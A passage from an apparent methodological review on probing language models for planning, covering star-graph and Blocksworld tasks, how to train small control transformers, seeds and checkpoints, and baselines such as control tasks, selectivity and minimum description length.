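| Star graph | Yes, with at least three nodes per branch | The prompt | Following edges from the correct earlier tokens |
| ALPINE | No | Its weights | Stored lists of nodes that lead to each goal |
| Blocksworld | Sometimes | Its weights (the rules) and the prompt (the piles) | Reading down the piles |
| Open grid | No | The prompt | Moving toward the goal's coordinates |

### How the source of the plans changes what a model learns

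There are many ways to generate training plans for the same task. A solver can produce efficient plans, or a program can take random legal actions and use the final state as the goal.

Emami and colleagues compared three sources of plans for Blocksworld and for Logistics, a simplified delivery problem. They fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 separately on each:

- **Random walks** of two to five legal actions. These often return to earlier states. In a sample with longer walks, the median plan had only 80% as many distinct states as steps.
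- **Cycle-free walks**, which can't return to a state they have already visited.
- **Optimal plans** from a standard planning program.

They used equal numbers of plans from each source. On new problems of familiar sizes, the fine-tuned models reached the goal 99.2% of the time on average.

The team then added each possible next action to the prompt halfway through a plan and trained linear probes to classify it as legal or illegal from the models' hidden states. Because more than 90% of the actions were illegal, they scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. By the middle layers, F1 was close to 1.0 for all three kinds of training data.

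Emami and colleagues used the models' output probabilities to measure how often a model ranked every legal action above every illegal one. On average, this happened about 81% of the time after training on random walks, 29% after cycle-free walks and 9% after optimal plans. These averages include versions of the models that also wrote out the state after each action. The probes gave these models nearly the same score despite the large differences in their outputs.

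The low figure for optimal plans doesn't mean that those models were bad at planning, because training only on good actions doesn't teach a model to give any probability to legal but pointless ones. Cycle-free walks likewise exclude some legal actions. On larger problems, the order was nearly reversed. With six blocks, one more than in training, models trained on optimal plans reached the goal 59% of the time and those trained on cycle-free walks 53%, while those trained on random walks never did. The legality probes still worked well on these problems, even for the models that never reached the goal.

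For a planning control, optimal or cycle-free plans seem better than random walks, in which many steps don't move closer to the goal. Whatever the source, the small model and the pretrained model should train on the same plans. Matching only the number of plans may not be enough, because two datasets of the same size can still cover different numbers of goals. Emami and colleagues' Logistics walks originally covered about 3,000 different goals, and their optimal plans covered only 320. They then reduced the larger datasets to match the smallest, but random sampling would probably have preserved much of that gap.

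In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast using the GPT-2 architecture. They trained one model on "foraging", predicting the next move in 120-step random walks on 4-by-4 grids. They trained another to output the shortest path between two squares, given a walk that visited every square once.

The foraging model developed something like a map. By layer 8, a linear probe could predict a square's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. To find out when the model no longer used the earlier directions, the team erased the hidden states of the direction words at different layers. On loops of four or more steps, accuracy was near zero when they erased these states in the early layers, but 100% from layer 8 onward. In the shortest-path model, accuracy rose only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, which suggests that this model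 kept recomputing its position from the directions.

The shortest-path model was perfect on its own task, but only 3.6% of its paths between opposite edges of a 5-by-5 grid were correct. The foraging model predicted valid next steps on 5-by-5 grids with 98.3% accuracy, although that is an easier test. Further training on random-walk contexts helped the shortest-path model perform better in new situations, but it still relied on the directions in every layer.

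Baumgartner and colleagues attribute these differences to whether the training data was exploratory or goal-directed, but the training setups differed in other ways. The foraging model learned to predict the whole walk, while the shortest-path model's loss covered only the final path. Trainin and colleagues found that this choice had a large effect on star graphs, so it could explain some of the difference here. The foraging model also never had to reach a goal, so decoding its map with a probe does not show that it represents a plan.

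### Choosing what the probe should predict

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, offer a useful way of thinking about labels. They borrow from reinforcement learning, where researchers simplify a problem by grouping together states that don't need to be told apart. How much detail survives depends on what the grouping has to preserve:

- **The full world state** preserves enough to predict what every action would do, along with the reward for it.
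- **Action values** preserve how good each action is in the long run. Two states s₁ and s₂ count as the same only if Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the best total reward available after taking that action.
- **The best action** preserves only what to do next. Two states count as the same only if the same action is optimal in both.

Their test task, REPLACE, describes a row of containers and asks a model to rearrange the objects in them. In one example, the model controls an agent standing at the second of five containers, which holds a creature and a letter. The full state lists where everything is and where it should end up. At the level of action values, the labels include the containers the agent still has to visit, in order (second, first, third and fourth). At the level of the best action, the only label left is that the agent should pick up the letter.

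The list of containers still to visit is the closest of these to a planning label, because it describes steps that the model hasn't yet written.

Li, Cao and Cheung probed several pretrained models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's success rate on the main version of the task from 3% to 88%. Models that did the task well tended to keep the information they needed to reach the goal rather than a complete picture of the world. Pretrained models that performed near chance didn't keep any of the three kinds of information well. The team also trained a six-layer decoder-only transformer from scratch and probed it as a baseline, much as one would with a small control model.

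A probe may therefore fail to recover the full state simply because the task doesn't require all of it. A probe's success can be ambiguous too. In Othello, you can work out most of the board from the full set of legal moves. A network trained to predict legal moves might encode the board because it has learned how the game works, or because the board is almost the same as the output it has to produce. Li, Cao and Cheung argue that the original Othello probes can't distinguish these explanations. They designed REPLACE so that the labels at each level would differ.

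Star graphs also need a carefully chosen label. At the end of the prompt, the correct first step is also the token the model is about to produce, so a probe that predicts it may only be reading the output early. A better label is the third or fourth node of a five-node branch, probed before the model has written the second. The chance level also changes. With 100 possible node names, random guessing is right 1% of the time, and a probe reaches one-in-three accuracy only after narrowing the answer to the three nodes at that distance from the start. This is one reason to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the problem text.

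Using more than one label is also worthwhile. Trainin and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer in any order and solved star graphs backward from the goal. In the ordinary transformers, the hidden states of the graph description grouped nodes by distance from the start. This grouping was much weaker in the diffusion models, even though both kinds of model could solve the problems. A probe for distance alone could therefore have missed the diffusion models' solution.

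### Splitting the data and renaming symbols

The same star-graph problem can be written as many different prompts, because its edges can be listed in any order. If the seven-node graph above always uses the same seven numbers, there are 840 distinct graphs and 2,520 problems, since any of the three branch ends can be the goal. Each problem has 720 possible edge orders, which makes about 1.8 million different prompts. A random split of those prompts would put nearly every test problem in the training data with its edges in another order. The data should therefore be split by graph, so that all prompts made from the same graph are either in the training set or in the test set.

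A larger pool of names makes repetition unlikely, since 100 names allow about 40 trillion problems of this size. But a fixed training set then covers only a tiny fraction of them, and Frydenlund found that models trained on such a set pick up accidental patterns. Generating new problems during training avoids this, as long as the program excludes the test set, as Trainin and colleagues' program did.

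Blocksworld leaves less room for new goals, because three to five named blocks allow only 1,013 states, counting those in which the arm holds a block. Emami and colleagues' full set of random walks has the same number of different goals. A test problem drawn from that set can combine a start and a goal in a new way, but its goal will rarely be new. Li, Cao and Cheung also split REPLACE by pairs of starting and target situations. Holding out whole goal states, or larger numbers of blocks, would be a stricter test. The probe's training and test examples need to be split in the same way, or the probe can memorize answers even when the model hasn't.

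The last choice is how to name the actions, objects and properties in each problem. Words like "truck" and "drive" may help a pretrained model because it has already learned their meanings, which a small model trained from scratch has not. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino et al., 2026) measured the effect of names by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen-3-1.7B, a pretrained model. The first was trained on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains, and the second on problems in which every action, object and property had an arbitrary name that changed from problem to problem. When each was tested on problems in the same format as its training data, the first produced valid plans 82.9% of the time and the second 71.4%.

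Results differed greatly between domains. The rate fell from 98% to 0% in Maintenance but rose from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld. The Blocksworld increase probably means little, since the original model scored 96%, 50% and 90% there after successive passes through the data, and Belcamino and colleagues report only one run of each version. Formatting mattered about as much as names. Removing timestamps, parentheses and an end marker from the plans lowered the average rate to 72.2%, and the Blocksworld rate to 4%. The small model and the pretrained model should therefore receive problems in exactly the same format. Each node name should also be a single token for the pretrained model, so that positions in the two models correspond.

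Star graphs and the grids used by Baumgartner and colleagues already have arbitrary names. For Blocksworld or Logistics, researchers could run the comparison with both ordinary and arbitrary names. If the pretrained model's probe does better than the small model's only when the names are ordinary, its advantage probably comes from knowing the words rather than from a general ability to plan. However, Belcamino and colleagues point out that using new names for each problem removes both the meaning of the words and the chance to learn what each symbol does. A third version, with arbitrary names that stay the same throughout the dataset, would separate these two effects.

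## Building and training the small model

The small model should be able to solve the planning problems and should resemble the pretrained model in everything except size and pretraining. These aims can conflict, because the methods that best teach small networks to plan often differ from those developers use for language models.

### Layers, width and heads

The size of a transformer depends mainly on its number of layers and its width, which is the number of entries in each hidden state. In each layer, the attention step has four matrices of width × width weights. The feed-forward network usually expands the hidden state to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes as many weights as eight more such matrices. The total is therefore about

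12 × layers × width²

leaving out the vectors for individual tokens and a few smaller items. For eight layers of width 128, the estimate is 1.57 million. Xu and colleagues used this shape for their small model and report 1.6 million parameters. Splitting the attention step into several heads, which can attend to different tokens at the same time, doesn't normally change the total.

Depth matters for planning because each layer can only build on what earlier layers have computed. A network that traces one edge per layer needs a layer for every step back from the goal, but faster methods exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu et al., 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can work out which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network of k layers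 that looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, or 33 steps with eight layers. Its tokens can attend to later ones, unlike those in a decoder-only model. Both figures describe what a network could compute with the right weights, which training may not find.

Xu and colleagues tried versions of their network with 16 or 32 layers, with two to eight heads, and with widths of 256 and 512, but all of them failed on the same longer branches as the original. Some also did worse on shorter branches. The original network was perfect on short graphs with five branches, but the version with eight heads fell to chance and the version of width 512 got only about 10% right. A larger control model therefore isn't necessarily safer, although Garg's results show that a model can also be too small. Width also sets how many numbers the probe receives, which matters when fitting it.

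### Position encoding and tokenizer

Attention compares tokens without regard to their order, so most transformers add information about position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on graph search and found that they had trouble with larger graphs. Decoder-only models with rotary embeddings had the same trouble when the scaling experiments were repeated on them. The natural choice for a control is the same position encoding as the pretrained model.

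Position encoding matters more when the test problems are longer than the training problems. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers to recognize whether the actions in a sequence were possible, using five planning domains. Models with ordinary attention didn't generalize to long sequences, but a model with no position encoding and "stick-breaking" attention did. In stick-breaking attention, token i gives an earlier token j the weight

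S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − S(i, i−1))

where S(i, j) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant j is to i. If two earlier tokens both score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the more recent one gets a weight of 0.9 and the other only 0.09. This suits planning, because whether a block is free to move depends on the last action that affected it. But if the pretrained model uses ordinary attention, a control with stick-breaking attention would differ from it in one more way. It is simpler to keep the test problems no longer than the training problems.

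The small model also needs a tokenizer. Xu and colleagues wrote each edge as two node tokens, put a marker between edges, and added the start and goal at the end. A graph with three branches of three nodes, not counting the start, takes 30 tokens in this format, and one with ten such branches takes 93. A pretrained model's tokenizer would work too, but most of its entries would never appear in the data. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the token vectors would add 6.4 million weights at width 128, four times as many as the rest of the network has. It's better to keep only the tokens that the problems use and split the text where the pretrained tokenizer does.

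Using symbols instead of words doesn't seem to change much for a model trained from scratch. Saparov and colleagues rewrote their graph edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and saw very similar training behavior.

### The training objective

Next-token prediction is the obvious objective, since most pretrained models learn that way, but researchers still have to decide which tokens count toward the loss. Xu and colleagues counted only the answer, while Emami and colleagues counted the whole sequence when they fine-tuned Gemma 2. Trainin and colleagues found that this choice had a large effect on star graphs, so the loss should count the same parts of the sequence for the small model and the pretrained model.

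If next-token prediction fails, another option is multi-token prediction, which also trains the network to predict tokens two or more places ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied it on the ALPINE task, where the network must store one fixed graph in its weights. Zhong and colleagues take ALPINE's score for each next node k, given the current node i and the goal t, and add a matrix A that turns these scores into scores for the node after k, called k′:

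score two steps ahead = Σₖ [Wᴹ(i, k) + Wⱽ(t, k)] · A(k, k′)

Training pushes A toward a table of which nodes are connected. If the network underestimates the probability that k′ is the second step toward t, and A records an edge from k to k′, training also raises Wⱽ(t, k). The network can then learn that k leads to t even if no training path goes from k to t. With next-token training alone, accuracy falls from over 90% to about 60% when a problem requires joining more segments. With the new objective, the network may also learn edges that don't exist.

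Using multi-token prediction to rescue a control that won't learn spoils the comparison. This training shapes the hidden state so that a simple extra layer can predict later tokens from it. A planning probe does much the same thing as that layer, so it would probably succeed whether or not the network plans. Meta and DeepSeek have both used multi-token prediction, so researchers should check the pretrained model's training objective before choosing one for the control.

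*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares next-token prediction with masked diffusion, the training method behind diffusion language models. Both kinds of model started from random weights and had the same data, training budget and number of parameters. On star graphs with five branches of five nodes, the next-token models stayed at chance (20%), while diffusion models could reach nearly 100%. A diffusion model attends in both directions, so it is a poor stand-in for a decoder-only model. But its success suggests that the next-token models failed because of how they learned or the direction of their attention, not because they had too few parameters.

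### A 1.6-million-parameter model on star graphs

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of a small planning model with pretrained ones. They compared how well the models solve star graphs and did not fit any planning probes. For each combination of depth and number of branches, they trained a new small network on 100,000 graphs. Depth is the number of nodes after the start, so a branch of depth 3 has four nodes including the start. Each network went through its graphs 500 times, for about 49,000 weight updates. It had to output only the first node of the correct branch, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat.

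Because the chance level depends on the number of branches, the team converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. A skill of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. An accuracy of 70%, for example, is a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

With two to five branches, the small network had a skill of 1.00 at depth 3 but only 0.00 to 0.03 at depth 4, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Training usually went through two stages. The network first learned to name any neighbor of the start, which raised its accuracy to 1/k. In the second stage, it either learned to look ahead, and its accuracy on new problems jumped to nearly 100%, or it began to memorize the training graphs. When it memorized, its training loss kept falling, but its loss on new problems rose and its accuracy stayed at 1/k.

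With ten branches, the network never completed the first stage. Its skill at depth 3 was −0.04, an accuracy of about 6%, so it often named a node that wasn't next to the start. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, but their other results make that doubtful. Larger networks also failed with ten branches, and the original network solved ten-branch graphs at depths 3, 5 and 6, though not at 4 or 20, when it was trained to write out the path backward from the goal. Writing the path backward is easier, but it still requires reading the same long list of edges. More branches may instead make learning slower. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports something similar for graphs made of many separate chains, where training on larger graphs helped more than using larger models.

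With this training recipe, the small network fails at depth 4, where each branch has five nodes. This is a problem for probing because five nodes is the shortest branch length that provides a good planning label.

Xu and colleagues also looked at how the successful networks found the answer. They measured how the last token of the prompt distributes its attention, added up over all layers:

backtracking ratio = attention to edges on the correct branch / attention to all edges

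A network that attends equally to each of k branches has a ratio of 1/k. At depth 4, where every network failed, the ratios for two, three, four, five and ten branches were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly 1/k. The networks that succeeded with three or more branches had ratios well above 1/k. In the clearest cases, the earlier layers attended to the goal and the later ones to nodes closer and closer to the start.

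A positive control needs this kind of evidence from outside the probe, but the evidence isn't conclusive. It covers only one token's attention, and the network may be combining edges at other positions. With two branches, the successful network had a ratio of 0.50, the same as if it were attending to both equally. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one branch and, if that didn't reach the goal, chose the other. A network with a ratio near 1/k may therefore still be looking ahead.

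The team then fine-tuned pretrained models on the same task. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model clearly beat guessing.

| Model | Training examples | Greatest depth | Branch counts solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
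| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Qwen2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the small network, but it reached no greater depth and did better only with ten branches. GPT-5.4, which the team couldn't fine-tune, reached depth 7 with three solved examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. These limits apply to the models tested, the newest of which dates from March 2026, and later models may reach greater depths.

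The gaps in the last column are odd. Qwen3-32B solved depth 5 with four or five branches but scored at chance with two or three, which should be no harder. Xu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of these failures could be bad luck. The amount of training data also varied by a factor of 1,000, so the table can't isolate the effect of size or pretraining.

### Mixing shallow and deep problems

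Saparov and colleagues got small networks to plan much further ahead. Their networks also had to find the next step toward a goal, in varied graphs of up to 41 nodes. They generated problems so that every depth from 1 to 20 was equally common, and added extra nodes and edges so the network couldn't find the answer just by counting a node's connections. A six-layer network trained on this mixture solved almost all new problems at every depth. Another network, trained on ordinary random graphs in which most problems had a depth of 1 or 2, already did poorly at depth 5.

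Xu and colleagues explain the difference by the mixture. Each additional step repeats the same computation, so a network that has learned to look two steps ahead is most of the way to looking three steps ahead. A network that sees only deep problems gets no credit until it can do all the steps at once. But the two studies differ in other ways too:

| | Xu and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues |
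|---|---|---|
| Depths in one network's training data | One | 1 to 20, in equal shares |
| Training examples | 100,000, each used 500 times | 883 million, generated during training |
| Attention | Earlier tokens only | All tokens |
| Graphs | Star graphs of one size | Varied graphs |
| Greatest depth solved | 3 | 20 |

Neither team varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much the mixture contributed. The amount of data might matter just as much, since a network can't easily memorize graphs that appear only once in training.

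Xu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the limit of three comes from the training, not the network. They first trained the 1.6-million-parameter network to write out the whole path backward from the goal, then removed the written steps one at a time until it had to give the first node immediately. With two branches, the network could then solve problems of depth 6 in a single forward pass. It got everything wrong at depth 7, and with more branches it still couldn't get past depth 3. Results from the pretrained models also show that learning to plan is harder than carrying it out. Qwen3-32B stayed at chance when the team trained it on problems of depth 6, but after training only on depth 5 it beat chance up to depth 8.

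A control may fail because of its training recipe, so failure under a single recipe doesn't show that small networks can't plan or that planning requires pretraining. For star graphs, a reasonable starting point is to mix problems of every depth from 2 up to the target and to generate new ones throughout training.

Even the hardest problems in the mixture should be ones the network can learn to solve. Ye and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, training on graphs a network's layers can handle leads it to learn the correct method, while training on graphs they can't handle leads it to rely on how many connections each node has. Leaving out the graphs the layers couldn't handle also helped standard transformers learn the correct method. Graph size is a separate constraint. Saparov and colleagues found that networks had more trouble learning as graphs got larger, and that adding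 parameters didn't help.

The pretrained model should train on the same mixture as the small model. If only the small model gets shallow problems or written-out steps, those could explain a difference in probe scores.

Networks trained on a mixture like this may also make better positive controls. Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights in their trained networks to see which ones affected the answer. They found the networks using the same method on almost every problem. The hidden state for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, or that lead to it, and each layer merges these sets. The sets can double in size at every layer, so six layers are more than enough for a depth of 20. They found no such pattern when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network.

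### Random seeds

A seed determines a network's random starting weights and usually also the order of its training examples, so two runs that differ only in seed can end very differently. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. In the star-graph experiment by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, some of the eight runs of the standard diffusion model succeeded while others made no progress.

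Language models show the same pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of a given size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the seed, and larger models succeeded more often. The paper's own experiments, on Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, link sudden gains in ability to the moment when a model learns the attention patterns the task needs.

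If small models are more likely to fail by chance, training only one biases the comparison in favor of pretraining. If a recipe works in 30% of runs, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time, and ten runs about 3% of the time. It's also better to report how many runs succeeded than to report only the average. If half the runs reach 100% and the other half stay at 20%, the average is 60%, which is far from the result of any run.

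Simpler abilities seem to depend less on the random seed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads appeared at nearly the same point in training across three seeds. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

Fine-tuned models need repeated runs too. Emami and colleagues used three seeds for each of their Gemma models. The models trained on optimal plans had a 59% success rate on six-block problems, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

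### Choosing a checkpoint

If researchers stop training too early, they may underestimate what a network can learn, because some networks memorize their training data long before they begin to solve new problems. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that, under some training settings, whether a network began to solve new problems within 150,000 steps could depend on chance. Xu and colleagues trained for about a third as long, so some of their failed runs might have succeeded with more training, although their tasks were different and their loss on new problems was already rising.

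Longer training can also make a network worse at some things. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on simple stories and tested it throughout training. Scores on three of their eight tests of sentence structure peaked within the first 2,130 steps and then fell sharply in every seed. Accuracy fell from 74% to 24% for ending sentences correctly and from 89% to 64% for adjective order. Li and Sreedhar call these tests "probes", but the tests appear to measure what the model writes, not what a classifier can read from its hidden states.

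Internal measures can also decline during training. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports that scores for how well a small network's weight matrices stored certain associations got slightly worse late in training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studied small networks that learned a general solution and later replaced it with a memorized one. None of these studies followed a planning probe through training, but a probe's score could plausibly rise and fall in the same way.

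The safest rule is to choose the checkpoint by its accuracy on a separate set of planning problems before fitting any probe. Choosing the checkpoint with the best probe score would inflate the result, especially if the researcher did this for only one of the two models. Probing several checkpoints is worthwhile if the researcher reports all the scores.

### A competence threshold

Researchers should also decide in advance how well a small model must solve the task before they probe it. Emami and colleagues tried to train a transformer the size of GPT-2 from scratch on their Blocksworld and Logistics plans. They give no scores, but say that it struggled to perform reasonably well, and they didn't use it. If they had probed it and found nothing, we would have learned little about pretraining. The model may have struggled because their datasets had only about 16,000 to 22,000 plans. A fine-tuned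 Llama 3 also fell short, so pretraining didn't guarantee success.

The threshold should be high because a network just above chance might look ahead on a few problems and guess on the rest, which would make its probe score hard to interpret. Saparov and colleagues counted a network as having learned the task only if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. For a control, accuracy on new problems is the better measure, and a skill of at least 0.95 would be reasonable on star graphs.

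It's important to apply the threshold before looking at any probe results. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in their seeds, and three were clearly worse than the rest. The study set them aside on quality alone, before measuring how interpretable any model was, because broken models can look deceptively easy to interpret. It still reported the results for all eight.

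Failed runs can also serve as negative controls. A star-graph network stuck at an accuracy of 1/k has learned to read the edge list and find the start's neighbors but shows no sign of looking ahead, which makes it a better control than an untrained copy. A checkpoint from just before a successful network's accuracy jumps could serve the same purpose. If a probe finds the third node of the correct branch as easily before the jump as after it, the probe is probably not detecting a plan.

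## Fitting the probes and setting their baselines

Once both models pass the competence threshold, researchers can save their hidden states and fit the probes. The probes' accuracies mean little without baselines, since 60% may be excellent for one planning label and worthless for another. Researchers also can't compare the two models' scores directly, because a linear probe has far more weights to fit when the hidden state has 4,096 numbers than when it has 128.

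### Guessing, surface features and shuffled labels

The simplest baseline is the score for always giving the most common label. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, probed GPT-2 for whether two phrases in a sentence refer to the same thing. After they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, their probes got 78.33% right, which is exactly the score for always giving the more common answer.

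Other measures need their own version of this baseline. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to judge whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid, then compared the probes with the models' judgments. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which the paper interprets as knowledge that the model has but fails to express. But the models were wrong half the time, so a coin toss in place of the probe would have produced 25%, and only the other seven percentage points are evidence of unexpressed knowledge.

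A surface-feature baseline is a classifier that receives facts about the problem text and nothing from the network. If it does as well as the probe, simple cues are enough to explain the probe's score. In Blocksworld, the features could include each block's place in its pile. In a star graph, they could include how often a node appears in the edge list and whether it appears next to the goal. The baseline's strength depends on which features it receives. Garg's Othello baseline was so useful because its features included who had placed each disc.

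Researchers can also shuffle the labels among the problems and repeat the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer. This shows what score the procedure produces when the hidden states have no real relationship to the labels. If that score is above the majority-class score, something other than the hidden states is raising it, such as picking the best of many results. Shuffling can't detect surface cues, though, because it also breaks the link between the problem text and the labels.

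### Arbitrary labels and selectivity

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task with labels that are arbitrary but consistent. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. No language model has learned these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can learn by itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random tags.

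Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the test on ELMo, an older pretrained language model, using a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers. At layer 1, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of only 5.6 points. At layer 0, where the vectors don't yet depend on the surrounding words, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

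For this idea to work in planning, the arbitrary label has to depend on something that appears in both the training and the test problems. If each whole problem had its own random label, no probe could do better than guessing on the test problems, because they are new. In a star graph, researchers could randomly pair every node name with another name, then label each problem with the name paired with its goal.

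This version measures only memorization, so a planning probe could have high selectivity and still solve part of the puzzle itself. A harder control label could test for that. One example is the third node of the branch whose end has the lowest number, excluding problems where that branch is correct. Finding this node from the prompt takes about as much work as finding the third node of the correct branch, but it doesn't help the language model solve the puzzle. If the probe predicts both nodes equally well, it is probably doing the search itself.

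Comparing selectivity between models is risky. Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's reasoning suggests that the arbitrary score should depend only on the probe, but it fell sharply on the random copy:

| Probe | Network | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | GPT-2 | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
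| Linear | Random weights | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Nonlinear | GPT-2 | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Nonlinear | Random weights | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |

The arbitrary score also depends on how easily the probe can identify the current word from the hidden state. A pretrained model could therefore have lower selectivity than a small control model just because its hidden states make the words in the prompt easier to identify. Reporting both accuracies along with their difference lets readers see this effect.

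The same study shows that two sensible baselines can rank methods differently. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also tested a method without a separate classifier. They trained vectors, placed in front of the text, so that GPT-2 would output the tag as its next token. On the random copy, this method got 13.14% of the real tags right, barely above the 12.58% for always giving the most common tag. By that measure it learned less by itself than either probe, but its selectivity on GPT-2 was 19.80, the lowest of the three methods.

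### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the labels from the hidden states. Voita and Titov measure this difficulty as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the labels follow a simple rule, the receiver can soon predict most of them, so the message is short.

The easier of their two methods sends the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help it, so each of its t₁ labels costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain it on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

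L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum covers every example after the first block, and p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label yᵢ when it receives the hidden state hᵢ.

Suppose there are 400 examples and four possible labels. The first 100 labels take 2 bits each, or 200 bits in total. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the next 100 take 1 bit each, or 100 bits. If retraining raises the probability to 0.8, the last 200 take 0.32 bits each, or 64 bits. The whole message takes 364 bits, compared with 800 at 2 bits per label.

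At layer 1 of ELMo, the description length was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the arbitrary tags, a fivefold difference, although accuracy differed by less than six points. Voita and Titov also found that description length changed little across ten probe designs, while accuracy depended on the design.

Their other method, the variational code, includes the cost of sending the probe's weights:

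L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here the sender and receiver agree in advance on α, a distribution over the probe's weights. The distribution after training is β, and KL measures how far it is from α. The expectation E averages over weights drawn from β. A probe that needs many precise weights takes many bits to send. The two methods gave similar results, but the block method works with an ordinary probe, while the variational code requires a special kind.

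Description length suits planning data because a program can generate as many labeled problems as the blocks require. But it doesn't identify surface cues, because a cue that is easy to read from the hidden state would also make the message short.

### Untrained copies

Probes can recover a surprising amount from an untrained copy. These are the accuracies that Li, Cotterell and Sachan found on GPT-2's architecture with random weights:

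| Label | Most common answer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.58 | 38.84 | 47.89 |
| Type of phrase | 35.66 | 42.67 | 45.24 |
| Type of named entity | 15.91 | 29.81 | 35.87 |
| Role in the sentence | 33.36 | 47.99 | 53.05 |

A researcher who compared the part-of-speech probe only with the most common answer might think that a network with random weights knew some grammar.

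The small control model and the pretrained model each need their own untrained copy, because width and depth affect how much of the prompt a linear probe can recover. Each copy should use the same initialization method as its trained counterpart, since the scale of the random weights affects how strongly the layers mix tokens.

Each draw of random weights produces a different network, so it would be better to probe five or more copies than just one, and to report the range of results.

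A pretrained model's token vectors can also contain a lot of information before any layer has processed them. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.5% of the time when the network started with pretrained word vectors and 61.4% of the time when it started with random ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Much of what the probe found therefore came from the pretrained word vectors, not from training on the task.

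This suggests another baseline for the pretrained model, a copy that keeps its token vectors but has random weights everywhere else. This baseline should matter most in Blocksworld with ordinary color words and least in star graphs with arbitrary node names.

Beating all these baselines doesn't show that the task required the information. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. With the simplest design, the probe for tense scored 82.2% on these networks and 82.4% on networks trained on equally many ordinary pairs. Scores differed slightly for some of the other designs.

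### A worked example from July 2026

Huang and colleagues ran several of these baselines side by side on a planning benchmark. Their label was the difficulty of a question, not a later step, so this isn't strictly a planning probe, but it is still a good example of how baselines can change the interpretation of a result.

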